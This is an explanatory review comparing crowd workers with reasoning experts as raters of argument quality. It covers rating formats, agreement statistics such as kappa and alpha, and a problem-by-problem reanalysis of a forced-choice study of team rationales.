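# Crowd workers and experts as raters of argument and reasoning quality

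## What is being rated, by whom, and how can the ratings be checked?

A rater is a person, or sometimes an AI model, who judges the quality of a piece of reasoning. Teachers, editors and analysts do this as part of their ordinary work, but researchers often give the task to people with no training in it. Research on raters compares untrained people with experts on how often they favour the reasoning that leads to the more accurate answer and how much they agree with one another.

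The rater sees two rationales (people's written reasoning for their answers) side by side and judges which is better reasoned. In one well-known puzzle, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. One rationale answers 5 cents and notes that the bat then costs $1.05, which makes the difference a dollar and the total $1.10. Another answers 10 cents, on the grounds that the bat costs $1 and the two together cost $1.10. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, collected both rationales from ordinary participants and edited them lightly, keeping them about equal in length.

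The 5-cent rationale is right, but it isn't obviously better written. It checks an answer without explaining how to find it, and the published English version mistakenly gives the extra dollar to the ball instead of the bat. The 10-cent rationale moves from premises to a conclusion, and its only fault is the premise that the bat costs $1. A rater who does the subtraction will catch this, because a $1.00 bat costs only 90 cents more than a 10-cent ball, but one who judges by how the argument looks may well miss it.

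### Why people collect such ratings

The oldest reason to rate reasoning is to mark students' work, but intelligence agencies have a more recent one. After the attacks of 9/11 and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 that required standards for analysts' reports, and "clear and logical argumentation" became one of them. An office under the Director of National Intelligence now grades reports against those standards. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues pointed out that nobody seemed to have tested whether two graders would give the same report the same grade. Their study was part of CREATE, a programme of the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. CREATE built software to help scattered teams of analysts reason together, and ended in February 2020, according to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*.

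A third use of human ratings is to train and test AI, and both depend on how good the ratings are. Developers train language models on people's choices between two answers, so the models learn to produce whatever those people reward. Human judgments are also the usual standard for testing models. Researchers who analysed text by machine long treated any mismatch with a human label as the machine's mistake. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) dispute this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, because careful people often disagree about the same texts.

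### Novices and two sorts of expert

A novice is a rater with no training in judging arguments. Many novices are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay by the task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are students who have not studied argumentation.

"Expert" is a less precise term because it covers two kinds of rater. Reasoning experts have training in logic, critical thinking or argumentation theory, while subject experts have training in the field the argument is about, such as chemistry or law. They tend to catch different faults. In an argument about chemistry, a logician will see that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises but may have no idea that one of the premises is false. A chemist may spot the false premise at once but miss the weak inference. This difference doesn't show in the bat-and-ball problem, which needs no outside knowledge,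 but it would in an argument about drug dosage.

Published studies use "expert" for people who know reasoning, people who know the topic, and people who fit neither description well. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) used six reasoning experts. Each had finished or was finishing a postgraduate degree in logic or the psychology of reasoning, and had taught and graded logic. In the 2019 study of intelligence reports, the fifteen raters were humanities graduates and doctoral students with experience of marking essays, whom the researchers trained on the official rubric for two hours. They did not have to know logic or intelligence work to be selected. Nakamura and colleagues separated their groups more carefully than most. Three doctoral students in political science did the main coding, specialists in the topics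 checked part of it, and 165 crowd workers formed a separate group. When a study finds that experts did better, that result is about the kind of expert it hired.

### Scores and choices

Raters judge arguments in one of two formats. In absolute rating, they score a single argument on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 3. In forced choice, they see two rationales and must say which is better.

Absolute ratings can carry a lot of detail. The rubric for intelligence reports has separate headings for sources, uncertainty, alternatives, logic and so on, with a description of what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent under nearly every heading. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) had raters score each argument on 15 dimensions. Such scores show where an argument is weak, and they can show that two arguments are both bad. But each rater has to decide alone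 what a 2 means, so one rater may give a 2 where another gives a 3, and even the same person's standard may drift over an afternoon.

In a forced choice, raters pick the better of two texts instead of scoring them on a scale. Raters in the 2023 study had to "decide which team you think justified their answer best". This is quicker and easier for raters, but it reduces all the differences between two texts to a single choice, which doesn't show how large the gap was. The strict version also doesn't allow ties, so raters have to guess when two rationales are equally good, and guesses lower the agreement between raters. Some researchers have therefore added a third option, "equally convincing".

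The number of comparisons also grows fast. Scoring n arguments once takes n ratings, but comparing every argument with every other takes n(n − 1)/2, which is 4,950 comparisons for 100 arguments and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues found that a sorting procedure from computer science could reduce these to roughly 2,000 and 30,000. The procedure assumes that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. This is mostly true, and the final ranking is slightly worse where it isn't.

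Forced choices and scores seem to measure overlapping things. Wachsmuth and colleagues used 736 pairs of arguments for which crowd workers had already picked the more convincing one. They compared those choices with the scores experts had separately given each argument for overall quality. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that the choices and scores always agreed. So a researcher who picks forced choice for its ease probably isn't measuring something altogether different from one who asks for scores. But the correlation is far enough below 1 that the format itself could still change the outcome.

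### Checking against an answer, and checking against each other

If the problem has a known answer, the obvious check on a rater is accuracy. In forced choice, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the rationale with the more accurate answer, excluding pairs whose answers are equally accurate. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

Accuracy in this sense relies on the assumption that better reasoning goes with better answers. It usually does, but someone can choose the right answer by luck and then justify it with nonsense, which is partly why Trouche and colleagues used problems with open answers. Someone can also reason carefully and make a mistake in the last step. Where a collection of rationales contains such cases, a perfect judge of reasoning would score below 100%, and some apparent rater error comes from using correct answers to measure the quality of reasoning.

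Most arguments have no objective standard against which to check a rating. Wachsmuth and colleagues give an example of two arguments from a debate website, both in favour of putting the common good above personal pursuits. The first is a list of people who changed the world by working for others, including Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King, and the second is the claim that giving is better than receiving. Raters found the first more convincing, but there is no way to show whether they were right. Researchers can instead ask several people and see whether they agree. This works for any argument, which is why the literature reports agreement much more often than accuracy.

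The two checks correspond to the old distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across raters or repetitions, and validity is how well it tracks what it is meant to measure. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with thermometers. A mercury thermometer whose repeated readings agree to within 0.1°C is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. But if the mercury thermometer's scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would be consistently wrong.

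People can agree on the wrong answer to a reasoning problem. In one problem used in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020), Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? In earlier research that the paper draws on, more than 80% of people answered that it cannot be determined. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George; if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. At an 80% error rate, two people picked at random will agree on the wrong answer at least 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In another of the paper's problems, driver A covers 100 miles at a steady 50 miles per hour, while driver B drives the first 50 miles at 45 and the last 50 at 55. Two thirds of the people in the original study said the drivers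 would tie, but B finishes about 73 seconds later because B spends longer at the slower speed.

These people were solving problems, not rating rationales, and a good rationale can correct a reader's mistake. In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three problems, including the bat and ball problem, and after each one read a single argument by an earlier participant. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched to it in 45% of cases. No student gave up a right answer for a wrong one. These results are encouraging about novices, but in the other 55% of cases students read a sound argument for the correct answer and were not persuaded. Raters who miss sound arguments in this way could still agree with each other very well.

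In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio (2008) argue that a study must show reliability before it can show validity, because if raters contradict each other, some of them are wrong or the scheme doesn't suit the material. High agreement doesn't prove validity, since two observers may share a prejudice. Efforts to increase agreement can even make ratings less valid. Nakamura and colleagues note that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, gives nearly perfect consistency but usually misses the concept the researcher cared about. Similarly, always choosing the longer rationale would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

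### Putting a number on agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

percent agreement = (items on which two raters give the same judgment) / (all items)

Percent agreement is easy to understand but also easy to misread, because raters agree on some items by chance. Two people choosing at random between two labels will match half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of items belong in one category, two raters who guess in those proportions will match on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

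Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes the free share out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. In an invented example, two raters each label the same 100 arguments "good" or "weak". Each rater calls 80 of them good, and their labels match on 80 of the 100.

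| | Second rater: good | Second rater: weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First rater: weak | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Two people who each called arguments good 80% of the time without reading them would both say "good" on 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "weak" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. The raters' 80% agreement therefore gives a kappa of only (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. They agreed poorly on which arguments were weak. In the table, at least one rater called 30 of the arguments weak, but both did so for only 10 of those. Had each rater called half the arguments good, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. In forced choice, chance agreement is normally close to 0.50, because a rater picking blindly between two rationales matches another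 rater half the time.

Real ratings also show that pairs of raters with similar raw agreement can have different kappas. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), which tested an AI system that retrieves engineering documents, three raters graded each document's relevance as 0, 1 or 2. One pair agreed on 76.7% of items and had a kappa of 0.51. Another pair agreed on 77.2% but had a kappa of only 0.36. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second.

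Kappa in this form handles two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, loosens both restrictions by counting disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha compares the observed disagreement among ratings of the same argument with the disagreement expected among ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of argument. In the invented case, the raters differ on 20% of arguments, while two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ 32.16% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.2000/0.3216, or 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful in messier studies because it can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some skipped arguments. It also lets the researcher weight disagreements by severity. On a numerical scale, the usual weight is the squared difference,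 so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2.

That freedom means the same ratings can give different numbers under different rules. Kappa also has a weighted version, and when the retrieval study used it with squared differences, its values rose from 0.51 to 0.69 and from 0.36 to 0.49. There is also no settled view of how much agreement is enough. *Better Together* calls anything under 0.40 poor and 0.60 to 0.74 good for its own coefficient, while Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold in their field.

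Low agreement can also result from vague instructions rather than poor raters. Nakamura and colleagues had the same three coders classify the same texts twice, first with vague instructions and then with clearer ones, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

### One rater or the average of many

All of this compares one rater with another. Many studies use the average of several raters' scores, and the reliability of that average is a separate measure, which is higher. Averaging partly cancels individual quirks, such as one rater's severity and another's fondness for long answers, so a second panel of the same size will produce similar averages.

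The intelligence-report study shows the size of the effect. Using the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient for numerical scores that is read on much the same scale as alpha, Marcoci and colleagues found 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of fifteen. Nobody had become a better judge along the way. The standard formula for this, due to Spearman and Brown, takes the single-rater reliability r and predicts the reliability of an average of k raters:

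reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rating reliability of r = 0.366 and k = 15 ratings averaged, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.90, as observed. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the idea by twice collecting 13 new ratings for each word pair in a word-similarity dataset. Alpha was 0.57 between single ratings and 0.94 between the two sets of averages. They recommend reporting both figures, the first to show how consistent the rating process is and the second to show how dependable the finished data are.

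Comparisons between groups can easily mislead when one study averages ratings and another doesn't. Wachsmuth and colleagues, for instance, computed alpha between the average of ten crowd workers and the average of three experts. Comparing that figure with another study's alpha between two individual experts would make the crowd look better simply because the ratings were averaged.

Averaging also does not remove errors that raters share. Suppose 80% of people get the Jack and Anne problem wrong in the same way, and a panel of thirteen people vote on it independently. The majority will be wrong about 99 times in 100, and a second panel of thirteen will almost always agree with the first.

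## How often do novices and experts choose the reasoning behind the better answer?

The 2023 forced-choice study by Marcoci and colleagues is probably the most direct comparison of novices with reasoning experts. All the rationales addressed problems with known solutions, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Crowd workers chose the rationale with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for experts. Within each group, raters agreed with one another more often than their accuracy alone can explain.

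### How the test worked

Teams wrote the rationales. The researchers invited 4,179 people from a research pool, and the 233 who accepted went into 18 teams: four of 5 people, six of 10, four of 15 and four of 21. In February and March 2019, each team had 48 hours to work through 19 problems, giving one answer and one rationale for each. Half the teams used a simplified Delphi method, in which members worked alone for the first 24 hours, then saw one another's attempts and tried to reach a consensus. The other half could talk from the start. Two of the problems turned out to be duplicates, which left 17.

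Some problems came from the GMAT and LSAT, the admissions tests for business and law schools, and others from published tests of syllogisms, abstract patterns and probability. The researchers wrote the rest, which asked teams to work out, for example, where someone had taken a photograph or how many sweets were in a jar. The teams produced 279 usable rationales, which ranged from 3 to 856 words and averaged 162.

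One of the probability problems shows what a pair of rationales could look like. A stranger is picked at random from 200 people, half in Group A and half in Group B. In Group A 20% of people have a flying licence, and in Group B 60% do. The stranger doesn't have one, and the task is to find the probability that he or she belongs to Group A. One team counted the people without a licence, 80 in Group A and 40 in Group B, and correctly answered 80/120, or 67%. Another team wrote out Bayes' theorem in symbols, explained the terms, and got 25%, because it had worked out the probability for someone who does have a licence. The wrong rationale is longer and looks more technical, so a rater who hasn't solved the problem could easily prefer it.

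In the first study, 218 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk read problems, each with two rationales side by side, and chose the rationale they thought was better justified. Each worker judged 26 pairs on average, and three workers judged each of the 1,915 pairs. They weren't told how large the team behind a rationale was, how it had worked or whether its answer was right.

In the second study, the six reasoning experts, all logic teachers, did the same task for nine of the 17 problems. The researchers picked these nine because they suited the experts' training and the aims of the funding programme. Two experts judged every possible pair of rationales within each problem, 1,162 pairs in all.

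To score accuracy, the researchers worked out which answer in each pair was better. On problems with several parts, the team with more parts right counted as more accurate. The accuracy figures exclude ties, which were common because most answers were right on most of the problems.

### The experts' lead was about ten points

Crowd workers beat blind guessing by 12 percentage points, and experts beat it by 24, with a standard error of 1 point for each group. But these figures cover different problems, because experts saw only nine of the 17. Marcoci and colleagues also compared the groups on those nine alone, using two of the three crowd workers' choices for each pair so that both groups had the same number. Crowd workers then scored 66% and experts 76%, so about two points of the original 12-point gap came from the choice of problems.

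| How the choices are counted | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All scored choices, each group's own problems | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| All scored choices, the nine shared problems | 66% | 76% |
| The nine shared problems, each counted equally | 71% | 81% |

The bottom row is a plain average of the accuracies that the study lists for each problem. It is higher because it gives easy problems the same weight as the others, even though they supply few scored pairs. On one abstract-pattern problem, 15 of 16 teams were right, so only 15 of the 120 possible pairs had a better answer to choose. Raters did very well on those 15, but they barely affect the accuracy across all choices. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the mix of problems and the averaging method, while the gap between the groups stays between 9 and 12 points.

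*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported different figures, 68% for crowd workers and 78% for experts. Both are plain averages across each group's own problems. For crowd workers, a success meant that at least two of the three people who judged a pair chose the better answer, so the 68% is the accuracy of a small panel. The later figures are the ones to use for the accuracy of a single crowd worker.

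If a rater either recognises the better answer or tosses a coin, a score of 66% means recognising it in 32% of pairs and guessing in the other 68%. A score of 76% means recognising it in 52%. Real raters surely don't fit this model exactly, but it gives a fair idea of the gap between the groups and of how far the experts were from perfect on problems chosen to suit them.

### Larger teams and quick decisions

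Larger groups usually do better on problems of this kind, so the researchers expected larger teams to write better rationales. As a second check on the ratings, they looked at whether raters preferred those rationales, and both groups of raters did. The table gives the estimated probability that a rater chose the larger team's rationale.

| Team sizes compared | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
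| 21 over 5 | 82% | 85% |
| 15 over 5 | 73% | 74% |
| 10 over 5 | 70% | 71% |
| 21 over 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 21 over 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 15 over 10 | 61% | 52% |

On this check, the crowd workers' results look almost identical to the experts', which is surprising given the ten-point gap in accuracy. Crowd workers recognized what made the larger teams' rationales attractive about as well as logic teachers did.

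The team-size result is also less reliable than the 82% and 85% figures make it seem. Most of the effect comes from only four teams of five people. Each wrote rationales for multiple problems, so one or two weak teams could account for much of the effect. Many members of the larger teams did nothing, so nominal size is a poor measure of how many people worked. Across the nine shared problems, team size had a correlation of 0.35 with the accuracy of a team's answers, but only 0.18 with how often crowd workers preferred its rationales and 0.16 with how often experts did.

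Both groups decided quickly. The median time per comparison, averaged over problems, was about 9 seconds for crowd workers and 14.4 seconds for experts. On the nine shared problems the crowd workers' figure was 8.8 seconds, so the choice of problems doesn't explain why experts took longer. Most comparisons were fast because they involved rationales that the rater had already read in an earlier pair. Two rationales of average length total more than 320 words, too many to read carefully in 9 seconds. First readings took much longer, which raised the mean times to 29.9 seconds for crowd workers and 26.8 for experts.

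In their 2022 paper, Marcoci and colleagues doubted that the crowd workers were less accurate because they hurried, since the crowd workers' shorter times went with slightly higher accuracy. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.11 over all 17 problems and −0.35 over the nine shared problems, compared with 0.07 for the experts. But these correlations compare problems with one another, and a correlation over nine problems is weak evidence. At most, they suggest that raters were quicker on problems they found easy. Testing whether hurried crowd workers would do better with more time would require varying the time that raters spend.

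### How much the raters agreed

Two crowd workers who judged the same pair chose the same rationale 70.58% of the time. Two experts did so 80.98% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.2 points either side for crowd workers and 2.3 for experts. With chance agreement at 50%, the kappas are:

crowd workers: (0.7058 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.41

experts: (0.8098 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62

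The crowd workers' figure is just above the "poor" band used in the study of intelligence reports. The experts' figure is in that study's "good" band but below the computational linguists' 0.67.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved a result about kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, which comes from research on machine vision. Kappa equals the share of items on which one rater copies another's answer, if the rater answers the rest independently with the same overall preferences. The crowd workers agreed as often as if one had copied the other on 41% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. For the experts, the share would be 62%.

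Raters who use a scale can agree about 70% of the time and still have a kappa far below 0.7. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a political forecasting tournament in which participants explained their forecasts and scored each other's explanations from 1 to 5. When the researchers split the scores into those above 3 and the rest, pairs of raters agreed 68.6% of the time, nearly as often as the crowd workers did in forced choice. The average kappa was only 0.12, because most explanations fell into the same category. Forced choice largely avoids this problem, since the better rationale is as likely to be on the left as on the right.

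The usual correction for chance may even be too severe for forced choice. In *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024), chance agreement can arise only when at least one rater is unsure. If both raters are certain, all their agreement counts as real. On that view, kappa subtracts too much wherever one rationale is plainly better. The forced-choice study recorded only which rationale raters clicked on, not how sure they were.

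### More agreement than accuracy can explain

Accuracy produces some agreement by itself. In forced choice, two raters agree when both pick the better answer or both pick the worse one. If each is right with probability p, and one rater's errors have nothing to do with the other's, then:

expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used this reasoning to test whether people and neural networks misidentify the same pictures. Two observers who are both right most of the time will agree on most pictures even if they work in completely different ways, so the study looked for agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. People's errors overlapped with other people's well beyond that level, but with the networks' errors only barely beyond it.

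The same test works for raters. The formula gives 53% (0.622² + 0.378²) at the crowd workers' overall accuracy and 62% (0.744² + 0.256²) at the experts' accuracy. Both are far below the agreement the researchers observed.

These expected values are too low, however, because some problems were easier than others. Suppose raters are 90% accurate on one problem and 50% accurate on another. They should agree 82% of the time on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, which averages 66%. Putting their average accuracy of 70% into the formula gives only 58%. It is better to apply the formula to each problem separately and average the results.

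| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Expected agreement from overall accuracy | 53% | 62% |
| Expected agreement, problem by problem | 59% | 74% |
| Observed agreement | 70.6% | 81.0% |

Even when calculated problem by problem, observed agreement exceeds the level expected from independent errors by about 12 points for crowd workers and 7 for experts. Agreement alone could therefore be a misleading guide to accuracy. Someone who knew only the observed agreement and assumed independent errors would estimate accuracy at 82% for crowd workers and 89% for experts.

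Raters might agree more than expected simply because pairs vary in difficulty, within a problem as well as between problems, and this explanation needs to be ruled out. One wrong rationale may contain an obvious mistake, while in another the same mistake is hard to spot. Raters would then agree on the obvious cases and guess on the others, sharing only a sense of which mistakes are obvious. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another comparison of human and machine vision, agreement beyond the expected level means that both observers find the same items hard.

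How much could this explain? Take a single pair, and let q be the probability that a rater picks the better answer on it. The difference between agreement and accuracy on that pair is:

q² + (1 − q)² − q = (1 − 2q)(1 − q)

If two raters each independently choose the better answer in a pair with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is no more than q when q is at least one half. So if raters chose the better answer at least half the time on every pair, their agreement could not exceed their accuracy, however much the pairs differed in difficulty. Crowd workers' agreement could then be at most 62.2%. It would reach that level only if they all chose the better answer on the same 24% of pairs and guessed on the rest.

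Observed agreement was higher than accuracy in both groups, by 8 points for crowd workers and nearly 7 for experts. If the scored pairs are typical of all pairs in this respect, raters must have leaned towards the worse answer on at least about 8% of pairs for crowd workers and 7% for experts. The shares would be that low only if every rater chose the worse answer on those pairs. Two problems provide some direct evidence of this leaning. Crowd workers picked the better answer only 36% of the time on one problem about criticising an argument, and experts did so only 44% of the time on the flying-licence problem.

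The scored pairs may not be typical, though. The agreement figures appear to include tied pairs, where both answers are equally accurate, while the accuracy figures leave them out. Perhaps raters never leaned the wrong way on a scored pair and agreed very often on the tied ones. Crowd workers would then have to agree on more than 71% of tied pairs, and experts on more than 81%. But accuracy can't explain why raters prefer the same answer in a tied pair, so on either account they shared some other criterion.

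That criterion could be a good one. If two teams both give the right answer but only one explains it, raters should agree that the explained answer is better justified. This must have happened fairly often, since some rationales were only a few words long. The criterion could also be superficial, such as length or a confident tone. The totals fit both possibilities, so they don't prove that the raters were biased, but they do show that raters may agree well for reasons that have little to do with who got the answer right.

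The published totals don't show whether this extra criterion is stronger among experts or novices. Replacing 50% in the kappa formula with the expected agreement for each problem gives 0.29 for crowd workers and 0.27 for experts, which would mean that the experts agreed more only because they were right more often. But tied pairs undermine this comparison too. On the abstract-pattern problem, the experts' expected agreement of 87% applies to only 15 pairs. On the other 105, raters have no reason to agree based on the answers, so the expected agreement is 50%. The real expectations are therefore lower for both groups and the real surpluses larger, by an amount that can't be calculated from the totals.

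The ratings are public, so someone could separate the tied pairs from the others and repeat the calculation. Splitting the data by problem as well would leave few pairs for each estimate. Each of the experts' problems has between 105 and 153 pairs, and Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the 95% confidence interval for this kind of kappa is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

### Six experts with a lot of practice

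The experts' results come from six logic teachers. The standard error of 1 point shows how precisely the study measured those six, but another six might have scored several points higher or lower. The crowd workers' average depends less on who was sampled because it comes from 218 people.

The experts also got far more practice. Each of the 1,162 pairs received two expert judgments, so the six experts made about 387 judgments each, while the typical crowd worker made 26. An expert who judges every pair for a problem reads all the teams' rationales many times, and can notice which answer most teams gave and start to favour it. The most common answer was right on most of these problems, so some of the experts' lead may come from exposure to the material rather than training in logic. The experts did worse than chance on the flying-licence problem, where only 7% of the answers were correct.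 That result fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well. A fairer test would give novices and experts the same number of pairs.

The comparison also provides little evidence about subject experts. Knowledge of street furniture and architecture helps in working out where a photograph was taken, but a logic teacher has no special knowledge of either. The gap between the groups measures how much training in reasoning helps on these problems, most of which contain all the information needed to solve them.

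### No way to call a tie

Marcoci and colleagues suspected that a tie option would have greatly increased agreement, because raters who found two rationales equally good would not have had to guess. In 2023 they added that a tie option might make the method less efficient.

People seem to use ties for close cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Voters called a tie more often when the two models were more evenly matched, and the correlation between the tie rate and the margin of victory was −0.575. Among the closest match-ups, the median tie rate was 21.1%.

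But a tie option also lets raters disagree about how small a difference must be to count as a tie. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some raters never called a tie and one did so on 25.7% of pairs. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. If one rater calls a close pair a tie and the other picks a side, they disagree, whereas forced guesses would have matched half the time. So a tie option might have raised agreement in the reasoning study by less than its authors expected, unless they had also told raters when to use it.

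### A better answer is only a sign of better reasoning

Raters had to judge which team had justified its answer best, not which answer was right, so they could follow the instructions exactly and still score lower on accuracy.

School data give some idea of how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) examined 20,964 answers that pupils had explained on a mathematics platform. Expert raters had marked 343 of them as right answers with flawed reasoning, which is fewer than 3% of the right answers. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of these cases. One was (−8) − (−5). A pupil who thinks that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the negatives make it −3, gets the right answer, but the same rule fails if the numbers are swapped.

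If right answers in the forced-choice study were as rarely flawed as that, flawed ones can't explain why experts missed a quarter of the better answers. The comparison is loose, because pupils working alone on school mathematics are not much like teams with 48 hours and a wide range of problems. A right answer with no flaws can also lose fairly if the other side argued better. It is safer to assume that the unevenness between problems carries over. The better answer may be an excellent guide to the better reasoning on most problems and a bad one on a few, so an odd result on a single problem could be due to the scoring.

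The researchers did leave out pairs in which the answers were equally good. JudgeBench, a set of paired answers for testing AI models as judges, also uses the final answer to decide which of two responses is better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a geometry item in which both responses reached the right number by muddled reasoning, but the benchmark still labeled one of them as better.

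In forecasting, the outcome is a much weaker guide to the quality of the reasoning, because a forecaster can reason well and be unlucky. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average rating of each written explanation with the accuracy of the forecast it supported. The correlation was 0.07 over 5,190 explanations from the tournament and 0.19 over 42,809 from a later study with different questions and raters. When they instead averaged the results for each forecaster with at least ten rated explanations, which partly cancelled out luck, the correlations rose to 0.40 and 0.33. The forced-choice study used reasoning problems with fixed answers, and its correlations were about that high even for single rationales. The share of comparisons a rationale won correlated with accuracy at 0.41 when experts judged and 0.34 when crowd workers did.

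## Does the experts' advantage depend on how hard the problem is?

The logic teachers' ten-point lead over crowd workers is an average over nine problems. On one problem the teachers led by 25 points, and on another they trailed by 8. Their lead was not generally larger on harder problems, if a hard problem means one that few people can solve.

Raters can also have trouble because two rationales look so alike that the fault in one is easy to miss, or because checking them takes knowledge the rater lacks. These difficulties don't always depend on how hard the problem is to solve. Tracing an unsigned passage to its source may take hours, but once someone names the source, a reader can often confirm it in a minute. A student may see nothing wrong with a faulty proof of a simple theorem, while a mathematician finds the error by the second line.

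### The nine problems that both groups rated

The table lists the nine problems from the forced-choice study by Marcoci and colleagues, starting with the one that the most teams solved. The last column is the experts' accuracy minus the crowd workers'.

| Problem | Correct answers | Crowd workers' accuracy | Experts' accuracy | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an abstract pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% | −5 |
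| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% | +15 |
| Criticising an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% | +9 |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% | +25 |
| Reading comprehension | 75% | 69% | 87% | +18 |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% | +12 |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Applying logical principles | 61% | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| The flying licence | 7% | 52% | 44% | −8 |

The experts' advantage over crowd workers was largest on problems that roughly three quarters or more of the teams had solved. On the problem at the top of the table, experts had almost no room to do better, since crowd workers were already right 98% of the time. Experts scored five points lower there, but with only 15 pairs to score, that difference comes from two mistakes in 30 choices by experts and one in 45 by crowd workers. Their eight-point deficit on the flying-licence problem is about twice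 its standard error. It is fairly safe to conclude that the experts had no advantage on these two problems, but less safe to conclude that they were worse.

The size of the experts' lead also doesn't match what they had studied. They taught logic, but their lead was largest on identifying an object, and it was larger on reading comprehension than on syllogisms. Perhaps they read more carefully. They took about 25 seconds over a typical pair of syllogism rationales, twice as long as crowd workers. But on the problem about logical principles, they led by 12 points while deciding slightly faster than crowd workers, so extra time can't fully explain their lead.

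### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to judge

On these nine problems, raters seem to be more accurate when more teams have found the answer. The correlation between the share of correct answers and accuracy is 0.77 for crowd workers and 0.93 for experts. Without the flying-licence problem, it is about 0.8 for both. The pattern is quite different on eight other problems that crowd workers rated but experts never saw.

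| Problem rated only by crowd workers | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising an argument (second problem) | 86% | 36% |
| Reading comprehension (second problem) | 79% | 52% |
| Predicting a move in checkers | 67% | 52% |
| Locating a photograph (third problem) | 57% | 74% |
| Complex probability problem | 51% | 55% |
| Locating a photograph (second problem) | 43% | 68% |
| Estimating the sweets in a jar | 23% | 51% |
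| Identifying the source of a document | 17% | 74% |

Here the correlation is about −0.6, while over all 17 problems it is 0.29. Removing a single problem can change that second figure a lot. It falls to 0.13 without the abstract pattern problem and rises to 0.49 without the second problem about criticising an argument. The share of people who can solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to how well novices will judge rationales for it. Nobody knows whether experts would have done better on these eight problems.

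Few teams solved the document identification problem, but crowd workers usually recognised the better answer, probably because teams that had found the document's source could point to it, while the others could only argue from the style of the text. On the second criticism problem, 86% of the answers were right, yet crowd workers preferred the worse answer nearly two times in three. Only about two of the 13 rationales for that problem can have been wrong, and those two could have produced the whole result if they happened to be well written. When nearly every team solves a problem, the accuracy score depends mostly on how convincing the few wrong answers are.

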